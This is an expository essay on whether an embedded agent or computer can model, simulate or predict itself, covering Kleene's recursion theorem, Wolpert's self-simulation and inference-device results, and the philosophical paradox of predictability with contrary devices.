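The self-model is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a program can contain its own text. It can store most of the text once and use it twice, first as instructions and then as quoted data. The recursion theorem guarantees that a program can always obtain its own code in some such way. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique in an example where an agent chooses between five dollars and ten, and the universe is a very short program that pays out whatever the agent takes. Each program refers to the other's source code. The agent searches for proofs about what the universe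 will pay for each choice, and if it searches for long enough, it takes the five dollars. The agent has room for an exact model of the universe that contains it, but it makes this mistake because of how it reasons about its own choice.

In an online discussion of the line about the agent's head, one commenter argued that being inside a world does not by itself rule out an exact model of it. Suppose two programs, A and A′, always behave identically, but A is 5,000 lines long and A′ only 1,000. The world is a program W, which consists of A′ and 500 other lines. An agent whose code is A has room for all 1,500 lines of W, even though it lives in W. A′ could not contain all of W's lines, because it is only part of W's text.

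I think this reply answers the claim that a part must have a shorter description than the whole, but it is weaker against the demand that a model capture every detail. W correctly predicts everything the agent does, but it reproduces the internal states of A′, which may differ greatly from A's. W may therefore be useless for predicting what the agent's memory will contain.

The fourth premise also has a gap, since an agent can store its model outside itself. A machine with 10 gigabytes of memory can simulate one with 100 gigabytes if somebody attaches a large enough disk, although it will probably be slow. Adding storage can therefore provide enough memory for any target of limited size, but there is a limit when the target is the whole world, because the disk is part of the world. Suppose a world has 12 bits, and six memory bits always copy the other six. The memory then determines the complete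 state of the world, itself included. This is possible because the copying restricts the world to 64 of its 4,096 states. But no bits are left for calculating what happens next, so the agent can't use its complete record of the present to predict the future.

### The big world hypothesis

In machine learning, the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in 2024, holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may be unable to learn one fixed best way of behaving and should keep adapting. Researchers have usually represented the agent's limits by explicitly capping its memory or computing. Lewandowski and colleagues wanted the limits to arise from the fact that the world computes the agent.

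Lewandowski and colleagues describe a world made of unlimited cells that all follow the same local rule and together can run any program, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a program running in a finite group of these cells, some for its observations, some for its actions and the rest for its memory. They proved that the size of this memory limits the agent's capacity, so there are sequences of observations and actions that it can't produce. A designer can make the agent as large as they like, but the world will always have more cells. The counting argument therefore also applies to a world of unlimited size. The rule of such a world may still fit on one line, so an agent could know it perfectly.

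They also proposed a measure of how well an agent keeps adapting, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

An agent that repeats one action scores low because its future is simple, and an agent that chooses its actions by tossing coins scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but learnable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues proved that the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so their experiments used prediction errors instead, comparing a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of it. By this measure, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

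Deep networks with ReLU units, a common non-linear component, failed to sustain their interactivity on a task in which the agent observes only its own actions. Deep linear networks sustained it by producing actions that resembled a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their scores a great deal, while widening the layers raised them only slightly.

These results are weaker evidence about prediction than the paper's title suggests. A predictor that stops learning is identical to its frozen copy, so it scores zero. The advantage of continual learning is therefore partly built into the measure. The experiment also had no outside world, so it compared learning methods and didn't test how much the size of the world matters.

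Because the Game of Life's rule is local, a cell's value after one step depends only on a 3-by-3 square of cells, after two steps on a 5-by-5 square, and after *k* steps on a square with sides of 2*k* + 1 cells. Suppose an agent occupies a 1,000-by-1,000 square and wants to know exactly what the cell at its centre will contain in 1,000 steps. The answer may depend on the present contents of 4,004,001 cells, about four times as many as the agent has.

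## How a computer can simulate itself, and why it finishes late

An agent that has room for a model of itself still has to run it, and more memory doesn't obviously help with that. Suppose a computer simulates the room it stands in. The room contains the computer, so the simulation has to contain a simulated computer, which is simulating a room with another computer in it, and so on without end. If each simulation can finish only after the one inside it has, none of them ever will. Wolpert discusses this regress objection along with a related worry, that a computer simulating itself and the rest of the world at the same time would have to be more powerful than it is. He compares this to an old argument that nothing physical can copy itself without destroying itself. John von Neumann refuted that argument by designing a pattern in a cellular automaton that builds a copy of itself and survives.

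Karl Popper argued in 1950, in a two-part article on indeterminism in physics, that no physical system can predict its own future states. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper saw both a physical obstacle and a logical one, which he derived from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Takács reconstructs the argument with an example adapted from Donald MacKay, who applied Popper's idea to human brains in 1967. A man called Peter has a computer that uses the complete state of his brain to calculate what he will decide later. Reading the result changes his brain, so he has to repeat the calculation with the new information included. The next result changes his brain again, and he never gets "ahead of the process". A machine that keeps a complete description of itself has the same problem, because every new entry is a change that the description doesn't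 yet cover.

A system can obey fixed rules and still be unpredictable, as Svozil points out with the example of Turing machines and the halting problem. Unpredictability therefore doesn't establish Popper's conclusion that even the world of classical physics is indeterministic. The argument about the machine's description is better, but it only shows that the description is always behind the machine's current state. The theory of computation shows how the machine can still complete an exact description of one of its earlier states.

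### Kleene's recursion theorem

The regress objection takes for granted that a program can describe itself only by containing a full copy of itself. But a program can store most of its text once and use it twice, as this instruction does:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who carries it out writes down exactly the same instruction, quotation included.

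Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem extends this trick from printing to every other computation. Let *Q* be any program with two inputs, *x* and *y*. Then there is a program *e* such that, for every *x* on which *Q*(*x*, *e*) gives an answer,

*e*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*, *e*).

So *e* does to its own text whatever *Q* does to its second input, *y*. If *Q* counts the symbols in *y*, *e* outputs its own length. If *Q* returns *y* unchanged, *e* prints its own text. Svozil uses this last case to show that any system capable of universal computation can contain a complete description of itself.

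The proof that Wolpert gives takes three steps:

1. For any program *t* that takes two inputs, let *S*(*t*) be the program that results from fixing the first input of *t* to be the text of *t* itself. Making this change is a mechanical edit, so a program can do it.
2. Write a program *k* that takes inputs *t* and *x*, works out the text of *S*(*t*), and then computes *Q*(*x*, *S*(*t*)).
3. Let *e* be *S*(*k*). Running *e* on *x* means running *k* on the inputs *k* and *x*, which gives *Q*(*x*, *S*(*k*)). Since *S*(*k*) is *e*, this is *Q*(*x*, *e*).

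In the printed instruction, *k* corresponds to the words outside the quotation marks, and *S* to the step of writing a text followed by the same text in quotation marks. The proof is short, but few people find it natural. Wolpert quotes a story in which Kleene's students asked how he had discovered the proof, and he answered that he just "fiddled around".

A program that has its own text still can't necessarily predict what it will do. Svozil notes that a complete self-description doesn't help answer questions that the halting problem makes undecidable. The theorem also doesn't show how a system could discover its own rules by observing itself, which is a separate and in general unsolvable problem.

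### Wolpert's self-simulation lemma

In a 2025 paper on the simulation hypothesis in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity*, Wolpert applied Kleene's theorem to a world that contains a computer. Let *w* be the starting state of the environment, meaning everything outside the computer, and *n* the starting contents of the computer's memory. *F*(*T*, *w*, *n*) is the state of the environment and the memory together after *T* steps.

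To simulate some other world, one loads the computer with that world's rules and a description of its starting state. For the computer's own world, the starting state includes the memory, and the memory contains whatever one has just loaded. The right thing to load therefore has to satisfy

*n* = load(*T*, *w*, *n*),

where load(*T*, *w*, *n*) stands for what the memory must contain in order to simulate, for *T* steps, a world that starts with environment *w* and memory *n*. Wolpert calls this a fixed-point equation, because the same unknown appears on both sides. It might have no solution, or none that a program could find. Writing out *n* inside *n* doesn't work, since that produces an endless string.

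Kleene's theorem supplies a solution. Take *F*(*T*, *w*, *n*), with *T* held fixed, as the procedure *Q*. It is computable as long as the world's dynamics are, so there is a program *n*\* such that

*n*\*(*w*) = *F*(*T*, *w*, *n*\*) for every *w*.

A computer that starts with *n*\* in its memory, and then receives the state of its environment, always stops eventually. When it does, its memory holds the complete state of the world *T* steps after the start. That state includes the memory's own contents at step *T*, which are typically an unfinished stage of the same calculation.

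The same *n*\* works for every starting state of the environment, but not for every *T*, because the chosen moment is built into the program. Another program can construct the right *n*\* from the world's rules and *T*. Infinitely many programs are suitable for each *T*, and they take different lengths of time.

The lemma relies on several assumptions:

- The world changes in discrete steps, by deterministic rules that a program can compute.
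- The environment has a finite number of possible states. Wolpert writes that he could relax this at the cost of a more complicated proof.
- The computer is universal, and its memory can grow by any finite amount as often as necessary. (For a single self-simulation it is enough that the computer can run that one program.)
- The program is in the memory at the start, and the complete state of the environment gets loaded into the computer before the calculation begins.

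The last assumption is the hardest to meet in practice, because somebody has to know the state of the whole environment, including their own brain if they are part of it, and copy it before it changes. Wolpert mentions that the copying alone could take a very large number of steps, and suggests giving the computer a special instruction that copies any number of bits in one step. The assumption doesn't contradict Breuer's theorem about observers inside the system they measure, because the memory ends up recording a past state, not the present one.

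Wolpert allows the "world" to be just a part of the universe, described in coarse detail. A sealed room with a thermostat and a computer would qualify if the computer's memory could grow. Wolpert leaves open whether real physics permits self-simulation at the finest level of detail, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

Wolpert also proved that no program can decide, for every possible world, whether that world can simulate itself. This follows from Rice's theorem, by which no program can reliably tell from the text of other programs whether what they compute has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Nor can a program decide, for every world, whether that world can simulate itself accurately up to some moment but not beyond. He infers that we can never be sure we don't live in such a world. The inference goes too far, because undecidability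 only rules out a single program that works for every world, and somebody might still find a proof about a particular one.

### How the regress ends

Kleene's theorem shows that the regress objection must be wrong, but it isn't obvious from the proof where the chain of simulated computers stops. Suppose, for example, the program is set to find the state of the world after 1,000 steps and needs ten steps of its own for each step it simulates. It finishes at about step 10,000.

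By then the simulated computer has run for 1,000 steps, so it has reached step 100 of its own simulation. The computer inside that one has reached step 10, the next has reached step 1, and the one after that hasn't completed any. The chain ends there because the calculation requires only the part of the inner simulation that is done by step 1,000, not a complete one. The result is accurate because the real computer had also simulated only 100 steps when it was at step 1,000.

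The Game of Life allows a larger version of the same arithmetic. Patterns in the Game of Life can carry out any computation, so it is possible to design a big square block of cells that behaves like one giant cell. The block checks the eight blocks around it and becomes "live" or "dead" according to the ordinary rule. Suppose that this takes 35,328 steps of the real grid, after which the block is back in one of two standard forms. Now arrange the giant cells so that they make up blocks themselves, those blocks make up still larger ones, and so on at every scale. After 10¹² steps of the real grid, the levels have progressed as follows:

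| Level | Real steps needed for one step | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real grid | 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Level one | 35,328 | 28,306,159 |
| Level two | about 1.25 billion | 801 |
| Level three | about 44 trillion | 0 |

Every level is present from the beginning, but levels three and above are still in their starting state. The whole grid simulates itself, because replacing every cell of the starting pattern with the matching block gives the same pattern again. The giant cells at level one therefore go through the same states as the real cells, but 35,328 times more slowly. This requires an infinite pattern, which falls outside Wolpert's assumptions, but the simulation still lags behind the real cells.

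Mapping Ignorance's popular summary, *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it*, reports Wolpert's result that chains of simulations don't have to degrade from level to level. In the Game of Life example, they lose no detail and each level can run the same programs as the one before, but they lose time at every level. In any finite run, only a few levels make much progress. Wolpert notes that people who watched a simulation of their own world would see it fall behind. It would show them a very accurate record of their past.

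### Tiles that simulate themselves

Some self-simulating systems have infinitely many active levels without delay, because no process in them has to finish. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (Durand and Romashchenko, 2019) describes one made of Wang tiles. These are square tiles with coloured edges, and two tiles can lie side by side only if the touching edges have the same colour. The aim is a finite set of tiles that can cover the plane only by forming *N* by *N* blocks that fit together in exactly the same ways as the single tiles do.

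Each tile's colours encode its position within its block. The tiles along the block's edges also hold bits that together make up the block's own four "colours", and lines of tiles carry these bits to a square zone in the middle. There, each row of tiles represents one step of a universal Turing machine. The machine checks whether the block's four colours match one of the permitted tiles, and if they don't, no tiles can complete the block.

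The bottom row of the zone contains the program for this check. Some blocks have to imitate the tiles of that row, so the program has to check whether each carries the correct bit of the program. This is circular, because the programmer can't list those bits before the program is complete. The solution, which comes from Kleene, is to include an instruction to look up the bit in the bottom row of the program's own zone. The programmer can write that instruction without knowing the rest of the program.

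The check is simple enough to fit inside a block *N* tiles wide. Durand and Romashchenko find that a zone about (log₂ *N*)³ tiles wide is sufficient for large *N*, which is roughly 8,000 tiles for a block a million tiles wide. The blocks then form blocks *N*² tiles wide, which form blocks *N*³ tiles wide, and so on forever. The regress objection describes this tiling correctly, but the regress does no harm, because the tiles only have to fit their neighbours. Each new level takes up more space instead of more time. A predictor can't avoid the problem this way, because it needs its answer by a particular time.

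### Why the full answer comes late

Wolpert's delay lemma states that a self-simulation always finishes after the moment it describes. The proof assumes the opposite. Suppose that the computer finishes at time *T* or earlier. By Wolpert's definition of simulation it then stops and keeps its answer, so the answer is still in its memory at time *T*. But the answer is the state of the whole world at time *T*, which consists of the environment's state *w*ₜ and the memory's contents *n*ₜ. (The subscript stands for time *T*.) So

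*n*ₜ = ⟨*w*ₜ, *n*ₜ⟩.

To finish by *T*, the computer's memory would have to contain its own full contents plus a description of the environment. If the memory contains *L* bits and describing the environment takes three, then *L* = *L* + 3. No finite *L* satisfies this, so the computer must finish after *T*. The only further condition is that the environment has at least two possible states, because otherwise describing it would take no bits.

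A computer that finishes late avoids the contradiction because its memory has had time to grow. If the memory contained 1,000 bits at noon, then at one o'clock it can hold an exact record of noon in 1,003 bits. Wolpert points out that simulating a later moment doesn't necessarily take longer than simulating an earlier one. A program for two o'clock might finish before a different program for one o'clock, provided both finish late.

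The proof depends on writing the answer out in full. In Wolpert's encoding, a description of the environment and the memory together is longer than the memory's contents alone. Other encodings can be shorter. For example, in the 12-bit world where six memory bits always copy the other six, the memory bits fully record the world's present state.

Kleene's theorem gives a more general way around the lemma. Suppose the environment doesn't react to the computer, and the computer is fast enough to work out *w*ₜ ahead of time. The computer can then write a short program *p* that would print *w*ₜ followed by the text of *p*. After writing *p*, it clears everything else from its memory and stops. At time *T* the memory contains exactly *p*, so *p*, which was ready early, correctly describes the whole world at that moment, including itself. The delay lemma therefore rules out a literal copy of the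 full state on time, but not a compressed description from which somebody could reconstruct the state.

### Computers that wait for the answer

A computer can satisfy the definition of self-simulation without predicting anything, and Wolpert describes several ways of "cheating". The crudest is to leave the memory blank until time *T* and then copy the environment's state into it. To exclude this, he introduces shielding. A computer is shielded after step *k* if its state at time *T* depends only on its own state at step *k*, so it can read in the environment's state at the start but not later.

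Shielding doesn't stop a subtler cheat, as the thermostat example shows. The room is at 20 degrees with the heater off, the computer is in a sealed box, and the task is to find the state of everything after ten minutes. The computer stores the number ten, the room's starting state and a counter set to zero. For ten minutes it only counts. Then it makes a second copy of the room's starting state, applies the thermostat's rules to it ten times, and gets 19 degrees with the heater on. It adds this result to the end of its memory, along with its processor's internal state at minute ten.

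The memory now contains, in order, everything that the memory, the processor and the room contained at minute ten. This is a correct self-simulation by Wolpert's definition, although the computer only started computing the room's state after minute ten had passed. Wolpert regards this as a mild form of cheating. But it is hard to say what is wrong with it, since every program that writes out the full state finishes late, and this one just does less of the work beforehand.

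The computer can also finish nearly on time. If it works out the room's state during the ten minutes instead of afterwards, and stores the result, it only has to copy a few symbols once the ten minutes are up. Wolpert leaves open how small the ratio of finishing time to *T* can be. If the computer can simulate its environment much faster than real time, this method brings the ratio close to one, so the unavoidable delay may be very short.

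Wolpert's last example has no fixed waiting time. The computer first stores the starting state of its environment. It then works out the environment's state at the moment it completed that entry, and adds this to its memory along with the processor's state at that moment. As soon as it finishes, it does the same for the moment it completed the second entry, and so on. It never has to copy its old memory, because the earlier entries are still there and serve as the copy. Each new entry therefore completes an exact record of the whole world at the moment the computer finished the previous entry.

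This is in effect the self-describing machine that can't keep up with itself. It is always one entry behind and skips the moments between entries. But each record is complete and correct, although Popper's argument might seem to rule this out.

### What a computer can work out about itself in advance

The delay lemma applies only to the full state of the world. The contradiction arose because the answer had to include the memory that contained it, so an answer that covers only the environment avoids the contradiction. The machine that gave four days' notice can still give it when it is part of the same world as its target. Wolpert doesn't discuss such partial answers, but his proof doesn't exclude them.

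A computer shielded from its environment can still affect it, for example by warming the room with waste heat, so the calculation must include those effects. If the heat depends only on how long the computer runs, the programmer can make it run for exactly an hour and include an hour's heat in the calculation. If the environment responds to the answer itself, the calculation has to include the answer before the computer has found it.

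A computer can also report some facts about itself early. One that stops at eleven with 1,000 bits in its memory can use some of those bits to record that at noon it will be idle and contain 1,000 bits. Similarly, an agent that has firmly decided to open a door at noon can predict that it will do so without simulating the thoughts it will have before then. For many purposes, such predictions are more useful than a memory's full contents.

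But even a single bit can be impossible for the computer to predict. Suppose it has to predict by eleven o'clock whether a certain bit of its memory will be 0 at noon, and store its answer in that same bit, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it writes 1, it predicts that the bit will be 0, but the bit is 1. If it writes 0, it predicts that the bit won't be 0, but the bit is 0. Both answers are false, regardless of the computer's speed or memory. If 0 means yes and 1 means no, both answers are true.

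## Systems that act against the prediction made of them

A computer that has to record its prediction of a bit in that same bit may be wrong whatever it writes. The same can happen when the target is a separate object, provided that the prediction reaches it. Suppose a predictor has to send a lamp the prediction "lit" or "dark" at eleven o'clock, and the lamp is wired to light at noon if it received "dark" and to stay dark if it received "lit". Either prediction will be wrong. Such a lamp is a contrary device, a physical system that does the opposite of any prediction it receives about its own behaviour.

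Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. It arises from five premises:

1. Determinism: the laws of nature and the state of the world at ten o'clock allow only one outcome for the lamp at noon.
2. Full knowledge: the predictor knows those laws and that state.
3. Computing power: the predictor can work out by eleven whatever follows from them.
4. Delivery: the predictor's answer reaches the lamp.
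5. A working device: the lamp does the opposite of what the answer says.

The first three premises seem to guarantee a correct answer, while the last two guarantee a wrong one.

The fifth premise is hard to give up, because a contrary device is trivial to build. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when it receives the prediction "green" and green when it receives "red". Any system that turns one of two inputs into one of two outputs can do this, even if all its parts are deterministic. For a perfect predictor to remain possible, something would have to go wrong every time it met a contrary device, not just occasionally. Ismael compares this to stories about a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather and always slips on a banana peel.

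### Whether the lamp refutes determinism

Takács rejects the first premise, arguing that determinism contradicts itself. This would make the paradox a stronger objection to determinism than anything in quantum mechanics. Scriven was more cautious in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). He thought his version of the paradox refuted determinism if determinism means that someone could in principle infer every event in advance. But he preferred to define it as the claim that every event has causes we can use to explain it afterwards, which the paradox doesn't threaten.

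*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) shows more directly why the failed prediction doesn't refute determinism. Suppose the predictor's program sends "dark" whenever it fails to find an answer that would come true. Then the predictor will send "dark" at eleven and the lamp will light at noon. Both events are determined, and anyone who knows the program and the wiring can work them out. Even the predictor can, but it still can't send a correct answer, because if it sent "lit" the lamp would stay dark.

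They explain the failure by comparing an embedded predictor with an external one, such as Laplace's intellect. Let *U* be the state of the world at ten o'clock, *P* the answer that the embedded predictor sends and *A* what the lamp does. Determinism fixes both:

*P* = *g*(*U*) and *A* = *h*(*U*).

An external predictor has to make its prediction, *P*\*, equal to *A*. It can always do so, because *P*\* is not an event in the world and nothing else constrains it. The embedded predictor succeeds only if *P* = *A*. But *P* and *A* already have their values, so this third equation may be false. With the lamp it must be false, because the wiring makes *A* the opposite of *P*.

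A lamp can't act against an external predictor. Its designer would have to make *A* the opposite of *P*\*, but *P*\* equals *A* by definition, so the lamp would have to be both lit and dark.

Rummens and Cuypers also suggest that a predictor will usually fail when the target's behaviour depends on the prediction. That looks too pessimistic. A lamp can respond to the two possible messages in four ways: it can always light, never light, obey the message or contradict it. Only the last leaves the predictor without a correct answer. If there are ten possible messages and ten matching outcomes, about 65 per cent of all the possible response rules make at least one message come true. (This counts rules, of course, and doesn't tell us how often each kind turns up in the world.)

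Rummens (2022) admits in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that it isn't clear what powers an external predictor, someone "outside of the universe", has, and that this may be a good reason to drop the concept. The argument about the lamp doesn't need an external predictor, because an ordinary bystander who knows the wiring, reads the message at eleven and tells nobody will predict the lamp correctly.

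### Whether the predictor lacks knowledge or computing power

Several philosophers have kept determinism and argued that no embedded predictor could meet the second or third premise. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst sorts their proposals by whether the predictor is said to lack knowledge of the world's total state, the ability to compute what follows from it, or knowledge of the laws.

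Ismael argues that the predictor can't know the total state. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, settles what the lamp will do, because something not on the list might still interfere. The predictor must also know that the list is complete, which it could never learn by collecting more facts. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so only events within one light-hour, about a billion kilometres, can affect the lamp between eleven and noon. But by eleven the predictor can't have learned what is happening at eleven throughout that region. Starting from an earlier state doesn't help, because the region that can affect the lamp always extends one light-hour further than the region from which news can have reached the predictor.

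This is a good objection to the claim that an embedded predictor could know everything, but it doesn't explain why the predictor fails with the lamp. A lamp in a sealed room hardly depends on what happens a billion kilometres away. Dorst makes a similar point against blaming the failure on imprecise measurements. Someone could build the device to turn on its green light whenever a lever is anywhere within a certain range, so that small errors in measuring the lever's position wouldn't matter. The second part of Ismael's account does explain the failure. However the predictor calculates the lamp's behaviour, it has to take its own answer into account, so the calculation needs its own result as an input.

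Richard Boyd suggested in 1972 that the function taking the world from one state to the next might not be computable. Dorst replies that it might just as well be computable, and that the predictor fails to predict the lamp in that case too.

Dorst rejects the assumption that the predictor knows the laws. He defends the Humean view, on which laws are patterns in everything that ever happens, including the future, and don't make things happen. Ismael, who held this view in an earlier book, compared a law to a play's being a tragedy, which depends on the whole story rather than any one scene. If this view is right, nobody at eleven o'clock can be certain of the laws, since they depend partly on events that haven't happened yet.

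All three proposals give up more than the lamp requires. In the example with the default answer, the predictor knows everything relevant about the lamp, calculates correctly and still sends a false answer. So the five premises don't contradict one another, at least as far as knowledge of the lamp goes. The mistake is to assume that a predictor that knows what will happen can also send a correct answer. Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin reached a similarly deflationary conclusion in 2021. According to Dorst, they hold that delivering a perfect prediction to a working contrary device is logically impossible, and that this needs no further explanation. Dorst would still prefer an explanation, as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true to one that shows only that it is true.

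### Keeping the prediction secret

If delivering a prediction is what makes it fail, the predictor can avoid the problem by not sending it. This lamp lights only when it receives the word "dark", so it stays dark if it receives no message, and a predictor that writes "dark" in a sealed notebook is right. A predictor that must send a message can send "dark" and write "lit" in the notebook. Rummens makes the same point about the result held in the predictor's memory. That record is a physical event in the same world as the lamp, and it is correct, but the predictor can't reveal it without making it false.

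Keeping a prediction secret is enough for someone who only wants to know the future. But an agent usually wants predictions in order to act on them, and its actions may reveal what it predicts. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent looks at a driver's terrible record and refuses to sell him collision cover. The driver can tell from the refusal that the insurance agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully as a result. Secrecy therefore works only as long as the target can't work out the prediction from what the predictor does.

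Sending different answers to different devices doesn't solve the problem either. A single lamp can't falsify both predictions if one is "lit" and the other is "dark". In general, as Scriven notes, someone with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions at once. So a team of predictors that covers all the options will include one that is right, but the team won't know which.

### A device that works out the prediction for itself

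Scriven's main argument concerns a person who can defy a prediction without being told it. He imagined someone who cares more about surprising the predictor than about which option they get. This person knows all the data the predictor uses and can calculate whatever follows from them before having to choose. If the data imply that they will pick a particular option, they can work this out and pick something else, which makes the implication false. Scriven concluded that the data must either contain a falsehood or imply nothing about the choice. Keeping the prediction secret would not help, because true data would not imply one.

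Suppose a lamp contains a computer with a copy of the predictor's program and data. The computer runs the program to get the prediction, then turns the lamp on if the prediction is that it will be off, and off if the prediction is that it will be on. If the computer can't finish in time, the lamp stays dark.

If a system can copy its predictor, it can avoid matching the prediction more reliably than by acting at random. A lamp controlled by coin tosses will match the prediction half the time, but a lamp that repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite will never match it. The difference shrinks with more options, because a predictor guesses a random choice among ten equally likely options correctly one time in ten.

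An outsider who knows which option the predictor has picked can still predict that the target will choose a different one. With two options, this identifies the target's choice, but with ten it rules out only one, which provides about 0.15 bits of information, compared with 3.3 bits for identifying the choice.

Scriven thought that his argument also covered statistical predictions. If the predictor says that the target will choose from the first half of the options *r* per cent of the time, the target can do so (100 − *r*) per cent of the time. This rule fails when the forecast is 50 per cent, because the forecast then comes true. The target could make every forecast false by never choosing from the first half after a forecast of 50 per cent or more, and always choosing from it after a lower one.

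His argument fails if the target's information is wrong. Suppose the owner changes the predictor's program after the lamp's designer has copied it. The lamp runs the old version, gets the prediction "dark" and lights up. If the new version contains an exact model of the lamp, including the old program, it can correctly predict that the lamp will light up.

### Whether both calculations can finish

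A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. The failure shows that the target is unpredictable in principle only if the predictor has enough computing power to finish its calculation and the target has enough to finish repeating it. But the amount each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it.

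A numerical example shows why the prediction fails when the predictor uses exact simulation. Suppose the predictor and the lamp's computer start calculating at the same time, and the predictor has to answer after four days, while the lamp acts after five. For simplicity, assume that neither machine needs extra steps to simulate the other.

| Speed of the predictor, compared with the lamp's computer | Can the lamp repeat the predictor's four days of work in five days? | Can the predictor simulate the lamp's five days in four? | Result |
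|---|---|---|---|
| equal | yes, in 4 days | no, it needs 5 | the lamp falsifies the answer |
| 1.2 times as fast | yes, in 4.8 days | no, it needs about 4.2 | the lamp falsifies the answer |
| 1.5 times as fast | no, it needs 6 days | yes, in about 3.3 | the predictor is right |

The predictor must answer a day early, which gives the lamp an extra day to compute. But if the predictor is more than 1.25 times as fast as the lamp, the lamp can't finish its copy of the calculation in time. It then stays dark by default, and the predictor's simulation shows this.

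For any predictor, somebody could build a lamp that defeats it, but another predictor could then be built that gets that lamp right. Scriven needed a single lamp that defeats every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson considered a target that can always delay its choice until it has finished calculating, however long that takes. But if such targets are possible, so are predictors with no limit on their calculation. When the two meet, neither can finish, since if one did, the other could too. Both would have to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

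Rummens and Cuypers reply that speed has nothing to do with the paradox. This is true of a lamp that receives its prediction. The lamp needs no computer, and it falsifies the prediction however fast the predictor is, provided the prediction arrives early enough for the lamp to react. Rummens and Cuypers also say that Scriven's version has the same structure, because the target's behaviour still depends on the prediction through the history they share. But a target that has to reconstruct the prediction needs time to do so, and a fast enough predictor can leave it too little.

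They do find another mistake in Scriven's reasoning, which is his inference that the data can't imply what the target will do. In a deterministic world, complete data always imply it. But somebody in that world may be unable to carry out the derivation, because it is a physical process that takes time and has effects. This fits Lewis and Richardson's criticism well, since the data imply the lamp's behaviour but the lamp and the predictor can't both complete the derivation.

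### Whether the halting problem is the root

Turing's program *D*, which does the opposite of what a halting tester reports about it, looks very much like the lamp. Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the resemblance matters. According to Rummens, Gijsbers constructed a version of the paradox in which undecidability plays an essential part, and claimed that undecidability lies behind every version. (A question is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it.)

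Rummens accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct but rejects the general claim, because in other examples everything remains decidable. The wired lamp, for instance, has two inputs and two outputs, and a two-line table describes it completely. A predictor that chose at random or refused to answer would fail, but an observer who knew its program could still work out what it would do. Rummens also thinks the conditions in Gijsbers's example are too artificial to reveal much about how people predict each other.

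Ismael makes a similar point about an argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd. Lloyd holds that you can't know your own decision in advance because that would require solving the halting problem, and because no general method is quicker than deliberating. Ismael replies that even a machine that solved the halting problem wouldn't help, because once you had its result, you could decide to do the opposite.

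The lamp and the halting problem are better described as two uses of the diagonal argument than as cause and effect. Turing's proof concerns programs that may run forever, but the lamp example needs only one wire and an hour. The halting problem is more closely related to Lewis and Richardson's contest between an unlimited target and an unlimited predictor, in which each waits for a calculation that never ends.

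### Wolpert's theorems about Laplace's demon

David Wolpert made the argument without the lamp. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007) and, more simply, in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he describes an "inference device" by its set-up, which includes the question put to it, and its conclusion, which is always yes or no. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, there is some set-up with which the device correctly answers "Does it have this value?" in every possible history of the universe where the device has that set-up.

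A computer that predicts whether the sky will be cloudy at noon is an inference device if it can always correctly answer both "Will it be cloudy?" and "Will it be clear?" Wolpert's definition also covers telescopes and memories, since it doesn't require the answer to come before the event. The device can arrive at the answer by any method, or even be right by accident.

His first theorem is that for every device there is some quantity it can't infer. The proof uses the device's own conclusion as the quantity. To infer it, the device would have to answer "Is your conclusion no?" correctly. But like the computer that records its prediction of a bit in that same bit, it is wrong whichever answer it gives.

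Wolpert also turns this into a question about the world at a later time. The laws of nature turn each state the universe could be in at eleven o'clock into some state at noon. *V* is the set of noon states that result from those in which Laplace's intellect is thinking "yes" at eleven. Before eleven, the intellect is asked whether the universe will be outside *V* at noon, and it answers at eleven. If it thinks "yes", the universe will be inside *V* at noon. If it thinks "no", the universe will be outside *V*, as long as two different states never develop into the same one. The intellect is wrong in both cases.

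Extra time doesn't help the device answer the question correctly, and neither does including the correct answer in its program. If Laplace built a second intellect to answer the questions the first can't, and an overseer to choose between them, the three together would count as one device, which would also have a question it couldn't answer correctly.

Wolpert's second theorem is that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other. Two devices are distinguishable if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice's answer is yes, and asks Alice whether Bob's answer is no. Their answers must match for Bob to be right and differ for Alice to be right, so one of them must be wrong.

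Another of Wolpert's examples shows why the proof requires the devices to be distinguishable. Each square of a grid holds a purple and a yellow particle, each pointing up or down. The purple device chooses a row, the yellow device chooses a column, and each device's conclusion is the direction of its own particle in the chosen square. To infer the yellow device, the purple one needs a row where the two particles always match, to answer "Does yellow point up?", and a row where they always differ, to answer "Does yellow point down?" To infer the purple device, the yellow one needs a column of each kind. But the matching row crosses the differing column at some square, and the particles there can't both match and differ, so the devices can't infer each other. If that row and column can't be chosen together, the devices aren't distinguishable and the proof doesn't apply.

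It follows that in any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Wolpert also defines a more demanding relation, in which one device can put another into any set-up and correctly report what it will then conclude. No two devices can do this to each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

### What the theorems assume

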